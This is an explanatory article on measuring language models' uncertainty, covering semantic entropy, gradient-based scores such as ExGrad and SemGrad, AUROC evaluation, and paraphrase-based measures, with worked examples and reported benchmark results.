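# Hidden-state gradients as a measure of a language model's uncertainty about meaning

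## What does it mean for a language model to be uncertain about its answer?

Uncertainty quantification for language models means computing a number for each answer that estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. A language model writes as fluently about facts its training barely covered as about facts it covered well, so the text alone gives a reader little warning. With a usable estimate, a program can withhold a doubtful answer or pass it to a person. The best-known methods for free-form answers ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* (Mingda Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced SemGrad, which needs only one answer and measures how sensitive that answer's probability is to small changes in the model's internal vectors.

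In this field, "uncertain" describes the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers and how those probabilities respond to change, and does not imply that the model feels doubt.

### From a question to the probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a token as a piece of a word, often three or four characters long, though very common words get their own token. The model first replaces each token of the question with a vector, a list of numbers, and then revises these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two corrections to the vector at each position. Attention computes the first from the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and a feed-forward network computes the second from the vector at that position alone.

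A hidden state is the vector that the model computes for one token position after one layer. A 12-token question passing through 32 layers produces 384 hidden states. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a hidden state near the start of the question cannot reflect later words.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by an output matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities,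 and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens.

These steps fix the probability of a whole answer. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with the three tokens "It", "'s" and "Paris", to which it gave probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 in turn. The probability of the answer is their product, 0.684. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

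log p(answer) = log 0.8 + log 0.9 + log 0.95 = −0.22 − 0.11 − 0.05 = −0.38

An answer's log-probability is zero if the model was certain to give that answer, and falls as the answer becomes less probable. It also falls as the answer gets longer, because each token adds a negative term. Many methods therefore divide by the number of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues describe this correction as having some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

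The log-probability concerns one answer, whereas entropy summarises a whole distribution. Entropy is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. Two options at 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69, while options at 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06. High entropy means that many outcomes are about equally likely.

### Gradients and the access they require

A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. In a toy model, the hidden state is a single number *h*, the vocabulary holds only "Paris" and "London", and the logit in favour of "Paris" is z = 2h. With two tokens, the softmax reduces to p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At h = 0, the probability of "Paris" is 0.5 and its log-probability is −0.693. Raising h to 0.01 raises the log-probability by about 0.01, to −0.683, so the gradient at h = 0 is about 1. At h = 2, the probability of "Paris"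 is 0.982 and the gradient is only 0.036, so a small change in h barely changes the log-probability.

Backpropagation finds the gradient without any nudging. It uses the chain rule of calculus, which says that the slope of a sequence of steps is the product of the slopes of the individual steps. At h = 0, log p changes 2 times as fast as p, p changes 0.25 times as fast as z, and z changes 2 times as fast as h, so the gradient is 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1. In a real network, backpropagation starts at the output and multiplies slopes backwards, layer by layer, reusing each partial product. One backward pass can therefore give the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to every weight and every hidden state that influenced it. This includes hidden states in the question, because attention carries information from them to the answer's tokens.

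An uncertainty method measures gradients without changing the model's weights, unlike training, which uses the gradients for the weights to adjust them. A hidden state is a vector, so its gradient is also a vector, with one slope per entry. A gradient norm reduces this vector to a single number, such as the mean of the absolute values. For a gradient of (0.3, −0.1, 0.2), this mean is 0.2.

None of this is possible through an ordinary chat interface. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where a user sends inputs and reads outputs, from grey-box access, which exposes some internals such as sampling probabilities, and white-box access, which exposes weights, activations and gradients and permits fine-tuning. But *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods,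 calls a method white-box even if it needs only token probabilities. Gradient methods need white-box access in the stricter sense, which means access to the model's weights and internal computation, including the ability to run backpropagation. An interface that returns only log-probabilities does not provide this.

### Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about meaning

A model asked "What is the capital of France?" may split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". No single string gets a high probability, but all three give the same answer, so the model is uncertain only about wording. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) divides uncertainty about wording into lexical uncertainty, over which words to use, and syntactic uncertainty, over their order.

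Answers to the question "What is the function of the STARD10 protein?" vary in a different way. Farquhar and colleagues sampled answers from LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. In one answer the protein had a role in the cell's internal skeleton, in another it had a role in the recombination of chromosomes, and in a third it had a role in the breakdown of lipids. The reference answer is that it transports lipids. This is semantic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the answer should mean rather than how it should be worded.

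Token probabilities mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning, because a model assigns probabilities to strings rather than to their meanings. An answer can have a low log-probability because there are many ways to word it or because the model lacks the facts, and only the lack of facts is a reason to distrust the answer.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A model's answers can spread over several meanings because of the question itself. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no extra context or training data would improve on a forecast of 50% heads. In question answering, aleatoric uncertainty usually arises when a question has several valid answers. A model asked to "Name a river in Europe" makes no mistake by spreading its probability over the Danube, the Rhine and the Volga.

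Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. The STARD10 question is an example, because the protein has a definite function that a model trained on more biochemistry could state. Ou and colleagues list specialised technical knowledge and events after the end of training as typical sources. Training on more data, fine-tuning, or giving the model relevant documents can reduce this uncertainty.

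The output probabilities do not show which kind of uncertainty is present. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) tested this on artificial questions whose answer was either 0 or 1. For the epistemic questions, the researchers drew the answer at random once and kept it, so that a model could memorise it. For the aleatoric questions, they drew a new answer at every encounter. In one reported example of each kind, the model gave both possible answers about the same probability. To look for a difference, the researchers then put a copy of the question, with an answer attached, in front of the prompt. A model that doesn't know a fixed answer should adopt the one it is given, but its probabilities for a random answer should not change.

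Some researchers doubt that the division suits language models. Ou and colleagues call it too crude, because the two kinds interact in the token probabilities and then accumulate from one token to the next. They prefer to sort uncertainty by whether it enters through the input, the weights, the token distribution or the decoding. How to classify uncertainty about wording is also unsettled. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) counts a choice among equally correct phrasings as aleatoric, which puts the choice of "It's Paris" over another correct phrasing in the same category as the choice between the Danube and the Rhine. The division is still useful for detecting errors, because it separates false alarms, such as a high score on the river question, from warranted ones, such as a high score on the protein question.

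### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty about the meaning of its answer, excluding uncertainty about the wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* a year later. *SeSE* (2025), which proposes a competing measure, calls it the gold standard for language models.

The procedure begins by asking one model the same question several times, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at temperature 1. They also sampled one at temperature 0.1, treated it as the model's best answer, and marked it right or wrong.

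The next step is to group the answers by meaning. One sentence entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, and two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other. The test has to include the question, because "Paris" asserts nothing on its own. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris". A second model judges whether one answer entails another. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to recognise entailment. Measured against their hand labels for 300 generations, its accuracy was 92.7% on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

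Finally, the method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, rescales the totals so that they sum to one, and takes the entropy over clusters:

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of cluster *c*. When token probabilities are unavailable, we can estimate P(c) as the share of samples in cluster *c*, which requires only black-box access. Farquhar and colleagues call this variant discrete semantic entropy and found that it performs about as well.

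Suppose ten samples for "What is the capital of Australia?" come out as follows.

| Answer | Times sampled | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 2 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 2 | Canberra |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 1 | Canberra |
| Australia's capital is Canberra | 1 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 1 | Sydney |

If every distinct string counts as a separate outcome, as it does in the token probabilities, the shares are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their entropy is 1.70, compared with 2.30 for ten different strings, so the model appears very uncertain. Clustering the strings by meaning leaves two outcomes with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33. If the six strings had named six different cities, clustering would have merged nothing and the entropy would have stayed at 1.70, so the entropy over strings is the same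 in both cases.

A model's sampled answers tend to form fewer clusters when it answers correctly. In Kuhn and colleagues' test on trivia questions, the ten sampled answers to each question had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

Clustering can also go wrong. When asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers landed in separate clusters and a harmless difference in precision counted as uncertainty. Nikitin and colleagues object more generally that clustering ignores degrees of similarity, so "apple" is treated as being as far from "granny smith" as from "house".

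### How researchers judge an uncertainty score

No one can observe a model's true uncertainty, so researchers test whether an uncertainty score predicts mistakes. They have the model answer questions with known answers, then label each response right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. These labels are approximate. Kuhn and colleagues accepted an answer if its word overlap with the reference passed a fixed threshold, and the *Nature* study used a language model to make the comparison.

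The usual measure of an uncertainty score's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect uncertainty score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Take five answers. Three are right, with uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.5 and 0.9. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 outranks all three right ones. The wrong answer at 0.5 outranks those at 0.1 and 0.3 but not the one at 0.6. Five pairs out of six are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

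AUROC depends only on the order in which a score ranks the answers. Multiplying every score by a thousand leaves the AUROC at 0.83, so it can be used to compare an entropy with a gradient norm even though the two have different units. For the same reason, a good AUROC does not make a score a probability of error, and anyone who wants to withhold doubtful answers still has to choose a cut-off.

Farquhar and colleagues report that semantic entropy, which compares meanings rather than wording, detects wrong answers better than entropy over strings, with an average AUROC of 0.790 against 0.691. But AUROC covers all mistakes, including those that disagreement between samples cannot reveal. For example, a model that repeats the same misconception in all ten samples has a semantic entropy of zero.

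### The cost of repeated answers

Ten samples require ten full generations on top of the answer the user wanted. They also form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions would take 90 calls to the entailment model. The number is usually far smaller, because a new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing cluster. In the Canberra example, nine comparisons are enough, provided that "Sydney" does not come first. Kuhn and colleagues report that one comparison by their small entailment model takes less time than generating a single token with the main model, so most of the computation goes into the generations. In a blog post on the *Nature* paper, OATML (2024), the Oxford group behind the method, suggests that about five samples are plenty. It estimates that the method takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer and considers the extra reliability often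 worth it.

Sampling also makes the score noisy. If a model gives "Sydney" a true probability of 10%, about 35 of every 100 batches of ten samples will contain no "Sydney" and score zero, while about 19 will contain it twice and score 0.50. More samples would reduce the noise but require more compute. *ESI* (2025) also argues that such methods estimate total uncertainty, when one wants only the epistemic part. For example, ten good answers to the river question produce a high semantic entropy if they name different rivers.

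Li and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty without the samples. They start from the idea that a model with a well-founded answer should keep nearly the same output distribution when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Their method, SemGrad, estimates that stability from a gradient at hidden states that encode the question's meaning. A single backward pass, run on an answer the model has already given, would replace the repeated generations and the entailment model. Another paper at the same 2026 conference, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, derives a measure of epistemic uncertainty from a squared gradient norm, also with one forward and one backward pass. The paper presents this measure as a lightweight alternative to methods that need too much computation for large language models or rely on training data that is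 usually unavailable.

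## What does the gradient with respect to the weights say about uncertainty?

The oldest gradient-based uncertainty scores use the parameter gradient, the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the model's weights. During training, the size of this gradient helps determine how far the weights move. If a trained network would still need a large adjustment to fit an answer, it has probably not learned much about the input, so a large gradient could indicate uncertainty. Researchers first developed this idea on image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list.

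### Origins in image classification

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, used gradients to detect images unlike a classifier's training data (out-of-distribution detection). Computing a training gradient requires the correct label, which is unavailable at test time, so they used an artificial label that marked every class as correct. They recorded the squared length of the gradient for each set of weights in the network, then trained a small second network to tell familiar from unfamiliar images using these numbers. With photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was 0.998, compared with 0.883 for a baseline that uses the classifier's highest class probability. Part of this advantage may come from the second network, which was trained on both kinds of image.

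A year later, Huang, Geng and Li introduced GradNorm in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021). GradNorm measures the size of the gradient that would push the prediction towards an even spread over all classes. They expected this gradient to be large for familiar images, because a confident prediction is far from an even spread, whereas Lee and AlRegib had expected large gradients for unfamiliar images.

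Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) pointed out this conflict in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* and proposed ExGrad, a score that doesn't use an artificial label. ExGrad computes the norm of the gradient of each class's log-probability, then averages the norms, weighting each by the predicted probability of its class.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Wang and Ji, 2024) added a theoretical justification and a refined score called REGrad, which reduces the dominance of the most probable class. The full method also gives later layers more weight and averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. It reached an AUROC of 0.881 at detecting unfamiliar images (house numbers) with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.534 for the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The advantage almost disappeared on a test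 of whether accuracy falls as uncertainty rises, which is closer to the problem of spotting wrong answers. On that test, the full method averaged 0.904 over four datasets, and entropy averaged 0.902.

### The argument from a single true answer

Training lowers the average of −log p over the correct outputs in the training data. At a minimum, the gradient of that average is zero. If a model has enough capacity and data to reach the minimum for each question separately, then for a question *x*

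Σ p\*(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x) = 0

where the sum runs over all answers *y*, p\* is the true distribution of answers, p is the model's distribution, and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. If only one answer y\* is valid, p\* gives it a probability of 1 and the sum reduces to a single term:

∇ log p(y\*|x) = 0

A large gradient would then indicate that training has not settled the question.

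Wang and Ji prove a version of this for classifiers. They assume unlimited training examples close to the input, all with the same label. At the optimum, the gradients of these neighbours add up to zero. Each neighbour's gradient is approximately the gradient at the input plus a small correction that depends on the neighbour's direction from the input. The neighbours surround the input evenly, so the corrections cancel, and the gradient at the input must also be zero.

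In practice, training brings at most the total gradient over the whole dataset close to zero, and the gradients of individual questions can still be large if they cancel one another. The argument also implies only that a well-learned answer has a small gradient, not that an answer with a small gradient is well learned. Since y\* is unknown at test time, the score has to use the model's own answer, and the gradient is also near zero for a wrong answer to which the model gives a probability near 1.

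### What the output-layer gradient contains

For the last set of weights, the output matrix, the gradient has a simple formula. Let h be the final hidden state, W the output matrix and z = Wh the logits. The log-probability of a token *y* is

log p_y = z_y − log Σ e^(z_k)

with the sum running over every token *k* in the vocabulary. The slope of this expression with respect to z_y is 1 − p_y, and its slope with respect to the logit of any other token *k* is −p_k. Together these slopes form the vector e_y − p, where e_y has a 1 at position *y* and 0 elsewhere. Each logit is a sum of weights multiplied by entries of h, so the slope for a weight is the slope for its logit times the matching entry of h. The full gradient is therefore the matrix (e_y − p)hᵀ.

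Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens, the model picks "Paris", and h = (1, −2).

| Token | Probability | Entry of e_y − p | Gradient for the token's two weights | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3, −0.6 | 0.9 |
| London | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2, 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rome | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1, 0.2 | 0.3 |

The L1 norm, which is the sum of all the absolute values, is 1.8. In general, the entry for the chosen token contributes 1 − p_y and the entries for the other tokens contribute the same amount again, because their probabilities add up to 1 − p_y. This gives

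‖(e_y − p)hᵀ‖₁ = 2(1 − p_y)‖h‖₁

which in the example is 2 × 0.3 × 3 = 1.8. Computing this norm takes no backpropagation, since the model has already produced both p_y and h. If ‖h‖₁ were the same for every question, the score would rank one-token answers exactly as their probabilities do and have the same AUROC. Most current language models rescale the final hidden state before multiplying it by the output matrix, which limits how much ‖h‖₁ can vary.

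Averaging the formula over the predicted classes, as ExGrad does, gives 2‖h‖₁ Σ p_k(1 − p_k). The sum is zero if one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Igoe and colleagues, who derived this formula, tested the sum without h or any gradient. Across six pairs of small image datasets, its average AUROC was 0.933, against 0.925 for output-layer ExGrad. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the scores were 0.799 and 0.694, respectively. They concluded that everything in existing gradient scores can be computed more simply from the hidden state and the probabilities.

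Gradients for earlier layers also depend on how the network computed h, so they could add information. But backpropagation starts from the same vector e_y − p, and these gradients too shrink as p_y approaches 1. Extending ExGrad to all layers raised its average AUROC on the small datasets only from 0.925 to 0.926. Wang and Ji found a somewhat larger benefit. On one pair of datasets, their score had an AUROC of 0.882 with the last layer alone and 0.902 with all layers weighted equally.

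Igoe and colleagues also tested the explanation that a large gradient shows a need to learn new features. They added one training image per class to the loss, so that the gradient would reflect how hard it was to fit the new image while still classifying the old ones. If the explanation were right, gradients from all layers should work better than gradients from the last layer, but they worked worse, with an average AUROC of 0.787 against 0.925. Almost all of this gap comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the all-layer score was at chance. On the other two networks the scores differed by at most 0.025, so the test is only weak evidence against the explanation.

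ExGrad has to be modified for language models because it is impossible to average over every possible answer. Li and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for SemGrad, took the gradient of the log-probability of only the generated answer with respect to the output matrix. If the answer has several tokens, this gradient is the sum of the gradients for each token. Its norm is at most the sum of their norms, and can be smaller because positive and negative entries can cancel.

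They also tested the answer's negative log-probability, so we can check how far this score differs from plain probability. The table gives AUROC averaged over three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. TriviaQA has trivia questions and SciQ has science exam questions, both with a single correct answer. TruthfulQA has 817 questions. Many of them are designed to elicit common misconceptions, and many have several acceptable answers.

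| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExGrad, adapted to generated answers | 0.834 | 0.743 | 0.641 |
| Negative log-probability | 0.838 | 0.750 | 0.605 |

On the two datasets with single answers, the gradient does no better than the log-probability. It does better on TruthfulQA, perhaps partly because one very improbable token can increase the negative log-probability without limit, whereas 1 − p_y never exceeds 1.

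### Why the argument fails for several valid answers

If a question has several valid answers, the gradient for each of them can be large even in a perfect model. For example, if the Danube, the Rhine and the Volga were the only valid answers to "Name a river in Europe", equally common and one token each, a perfect model would give each a probability of 1/3. The output-layer norm for each river would be 2 × (2/3) × ‖h‖₁, or about 1.33‖h‖₁. Only the average of the three gradients would be zero, because training on one river raises its probability and lowers those of the other two.

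A model that has no information about the STARD10 protein and splits its probability evenly over three guesses gets the same score of 1.33‖h‖₁, if h has the same norm. The score therefore cannot distinguish the harmless spread over rivers from the lack of information about the protein. Alternative wordings cause the same problem, even for questions about a single fact, because these rarely have only one valid answer string.

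Averaging the gradients before taking the norm does not help unless the true distribution is known. Under the model's own distribution, the average is zero for every model, trained or not:

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The average gradient of log p(y) under the model's own distribution is zero, because p(y)∇ log p(y) equals ∇p(y) and the probabilities always add up to 1. ExGrad avoids this by averaging the gradients' norms, which cannot cancel, but it then measures the spread of the distribution whatever its cause. An average under the true distribution would be informative, but computing it requires a list of the valid answers and their frequencies. Li and colleagues add that even approximating this average is impractical for a language model because there are so many possible answers.

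ExGrad's AUROC fell from 0.834 on TriviaQA to 0.641 on TruthfulQA, which fits this analysis. The drop is not strong evidence, because semantic entropy, which uses no gradients, fell from 0.800 to 0.631 on the same questions. TruthfulQA also differs from TriviaQA in its focus on misconceptions. Li and colleagues say their parameter-gradient score does well on TriviaQA because it measures how sharply the model's distribution concentrates on one answer, and confident wrong answers are rare on that dataset.

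### Gradient norms as variance across plausible weights

A different justification holds even when there is no single true answer. Training produces one set of weights, but other sets might have fitted the training data about as well. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior distribution describes how plausible each set is, given the data. If plausible sets of weights give an answer different probabilities, the data have not determined that probability, and its variance across the sets measures epistemic uncertainty.

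Wang and Ji had already proved a bound on how much random changes in the weights alter the output distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is at most ExGrad times the average size of the changes. This bound is very loose for small changes. The part of the divergence proportional to the change is zero, by the identity in the river example, so the divergence shrinks with the square of the change, while the bound shrinks only in proportion to it.

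*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, by Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, estimates the variance directly. It uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the probability with a straight-line approximation around the trained weights θ\*:

p(θ) ≈ p(θ\*) + gᵀ(θ − θ\*)

Here g is the gradient of the probability, not of its logarithm. The variance of this expression is gᵀCg, where C is the covariance matrix of the weights, which records how much each weight varies and which weights vary together. For a model with billions of weights, C is far too large to compute. The paper assumes C is isotropic, meaning all weights vary equally and independently. The variance is then the squared gradient norm ‖g‖² times an unknown constant σ².

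For example, suppose the gradient with respect to two weights is (0.3, −0.4). Its squared norm is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. If each weight has a variance of 0.01, the probability has a variance of 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

The constant σ² does not affect how the score ranks one model's answers, but it can differ between models, so their scores are not comparable. For aleatoric uncertainty, the same expansion gives p(1 − p), which needs no gradient. For an answer with several tokens, the paper applies the expansion to the average token probability, because the product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly with length.

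Treating all weights as equally uncertain is a strong assumption. Grünefeld and colleagues defend it partly by arguing that the alternatives may be worse. Estimating C requires the training data, which language model developers rarely release, and an estimate from other data is biased towards whatever those data cover. To measure this bias, they trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort newsgroup posts by topic, then estimated covariances from one subject area at a time. They compared each resulting uncertainty ranking with a ranking based on all areas, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely. The correlation was 0.979 for the isotropic assumption, between 0.920 and 0.962 for the single-area estimates, and 0.984 for a representative sample of all areas. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that the usual approximations to C become nearly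 isotropic in very large networks.

### The check against Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw many samples from a distribution, in this case many plausible settings of the weights. The variance of the predictions across these samples is a reference against which to check ‖g‖², but computing it is feasible only for small networks. Grünefeld and colleagues compared the two on artificial problems with one or two input variables.

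On two-class classification problems, the Spearman correlation between ‖g‖² and the reference was 0.99 for a straight boundary, 0.68 for a pattern in which opposite corners share a class, and 0.44 for concentric rings. With more than two classes, it was between 0.91 and 0.97. Replacing the isotropic assumption with an estimated covariance raised the correlation on the two-class rings problem only to 0.46, so the assumption was probably not the main source of error there. The assumption mattered more for predicting a continuous quantity. On a curved function, the correlation was 0.81 with the isotropic assumption and 0.97 with an estimated covariance.

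They also varied the size of the network on a rings problem. The correlation was 0.97 with 12 parameters, fell unevenly to 0.66 with about 17,000, and rose to 0.87 with about a million. The language models in the paper have thousands of times more parameters than the largest of these networks. With a second reference method, they could test networks of up to 67 million parameters, and the correlation stayed at 0.96 or above. This test is more lenient because the second method also treats the weights as varying independently, which is part of the isotropic assumption.

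### Results on question answering

A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty does not necessarily predict mistakes, so Grünefeld and colleagues also tested their scores on answers from four language models, all compressed to lower numerical precision. The table shows the average AUROC. P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. The combined score comes from a logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on labelled answers to weight the epistemic and aleatoric scores.

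| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic, ‖g‖² | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The paper's abstract describes the combined score as near chance on TriviaQA, but in the detailed results only the epistemic score is. On TruthfulQA, the combined score had the highest average. Most of that performance came from p(1 − p), which requires only token probabilities. Adding the gradient raised the AUROC by 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.054). On TriviaQA, the gain was 0.006 and not statistically significant.

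The gradient's usefulness also varied widely between models. For Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, the epistemic score alone reached an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA but only 0.42 on TriviaQA, where correct answers tended to have larger gradients than wrong ones. Classifiers trained on the gradient scores of three models and tested on the fourth had an average AUROC below 0.5 on both datasets. Anyone using the score would therefore have to calibrate it separately for each model.

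Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can recall a false fact as firmly as a true one, which would make uncertainty a poor guide to whether an answer is correct on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, a popular misconception competes with the truth, and the gradient may reflect that conflict.

### Why the two studies disagree

Li and colleagues found the opposite ordering, with output-layer gradients doing much better on TriviaQA than on TruthfulQA. The epistemic score of Grünefeld and colleagues differs by only 0.03 between the two datasets, which is small compared with the variation between models. The two studies differ more on TriviaQA itself, where one reports 0.83 and the other 0.52.

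One possible reason is that Li and colleagues differentiate the log-probability, while Grünefeld and colleagues differentiate the probability. Since ∇p = p∇ log p, the gradient of the probability has an extra factor of p. For a single token at the output layer, this factor changes the L1 norm from 2(1 − p)‖h‖₁ to 2p(1 − p)‖h‖₁.

| Probability of the token | Gradient norm of log p, divided by ‖h‖₁ | Gradient norm of p, divided by ‖h‖₁ |
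|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.095 |

The gradient norm for log p keeps rising as the token becomes less probable, but the norm for p peaks at a probability of 0.5 and then falls, so a token with a probability of 0.05 gets the same score as one with 0.95. The squared norm in the isotropic paper also peaks at intermediate probabilities. If the least probable answers are the most likely to be wrong, as the good results for log-probability on TriviaQA suggest, the extra factor of p would give some of those answers low uncertainty scores.

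This explanation is an inference from the formulas, and neither paper tests it. It can account for only part of the gap, because the aleatoric score p(1 − p) peaks at the same value of p but still reached 0.60 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.52 for the squared gradient norm.

The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to gradients. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA in Li and colleagues' tests and 0.55 in Grünefeld and colleagues', almost as large a gap as the one between the gradient scores. The two teams used different language models, and only Grünefeld and colleagues report compressing theirs. One team labelled answers as right or wrong with a small model trained to compare answers, while the other used a language model as judge. Li and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which tends to give longer answers higher scores, whereas Grünefeld and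 colleagues averaged the token probabilities. Until someone computes both gradients for the same answers from the same models, the disagreement is weak evidence about which kinds of question suit parameter gradients.

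## Why should a gradient at a hidden state reflect uncertainty about meaning?

A parameter gradient is large for any answer that shares probability with other valid answers. SemGrad is meant to avoid this by taking the gradient at hidden states instead. The reasoning is that a model that has learned the capital of Australia should answer "Canberra" however the question is worded.

### The argument from paraphrases

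The reasoning in *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* comes down to five steps:

1. Questions with the same meaning have nearly the same true distribution of answers.
2. A model that has learned the answer to a question comes close to this true distribution, both for the question and for its paraphrases.
3. Some hidden states encode the question's meaning, so paraphrases produce nearby vectors and different questions produce distant ones.
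4. A small enough move of such a hidden state therefore amounts to rewording the question.
5. If the model has learned the answer, small moves of the hidden state barely change the answer's probability, and the gradient there is close to zero.

A large gradient then suggests that the model's distribution differs from the true one around this question. Li and colleagues relate this instability to epistemic uncertainty, because it reflects missing knowledge of how people would answer.

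The five steps don't require a question to have a single valid answer. If the true distribution gives the Danube, the Rhine and the Volga a probability of 1/3 each for every wording of the river question, a perfect model assigns the same probabilities, and the gradient is zero for all three rivers. This is why Li and colleagues say that their score assumes nothing about the shape of the true distribution. It does assume that the distribution stays the same when the wording changes.

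That assumption is safer for meanings than for strings. People match their phrasing to the question, so they are likely to answer "Do you know the capital of France?" with "Yes, it's Paris" and "Capital of France?" with "Paris". The true distribution over strings therefore shifts a little even when the distribution over meanings does not. *ESI*, an earlier paper with the same first author, includes this effect in a diagram of how an answer comes about. One path runs from the question's words to its meaning, then to the answer's meaning and finally to the answer's words. The diagram also links the asker's language habits to the answerer's, which creates a correlation between their words that has nothing to do with knowledge. A model that relies on such correlations can fail when a question it answers correctly is put in unfamiliar words.

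*ESI* also gives a more formal argument for treating instability as epistemic uncertainty. The ideal measure would be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's distribution and the true one, averaged over paraphrases of the question. The true distribution is unknown, so the paper replaces it with the model's own distribution given another paraphrase. It justifies this by analogy with Bayesian methods that compare the predictions of different plausible sets of weights.

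The substitution works if the model's errors vary from one wording to the next. Suppose instead that a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 and "Canberra" 0.05 for every wording of the question about Australia, while the true distribution is 0.01 and 0.99. The divergence between any two paraphrases is zero, but the divergence from the truth is about 4.2. Like the argument for parameter gradients, the five steps therefore don't show that a model with a small gradient knows the answer.

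### Do answers that change under paraphrase tend to be wrong?

Researchers can test the idea without gradients by rewording a question and measuring how the model's output changes. In *ESI*, a model answered a question, and another model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote five paraphrases of it. *ESI* then attached the original answer to each paraphrase and compared the first model's probability distribution at each token of the answer with its distribution at the same token after the original question. It measured the difference by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

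The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models in the main experiment, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. SAR is a sampling-based method that gives more weight to the most relevant tokens and sentences. AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions with several plausible answers, and CoQA supplies a document that contains the answer.

| Dataset | *ESI*, with paraphrases | SAR | Semantic entropy |
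|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.748 | 0.735 | 0.709 |
| TriviaQA | 0.831 | 0.813 | 0.800 |
| CoQA | 0.766 | 0.734 | 0.700 |
| AmbigQA | 0.763 | 0.728 | 0.729 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.693 | 0.657 | 0.630 |

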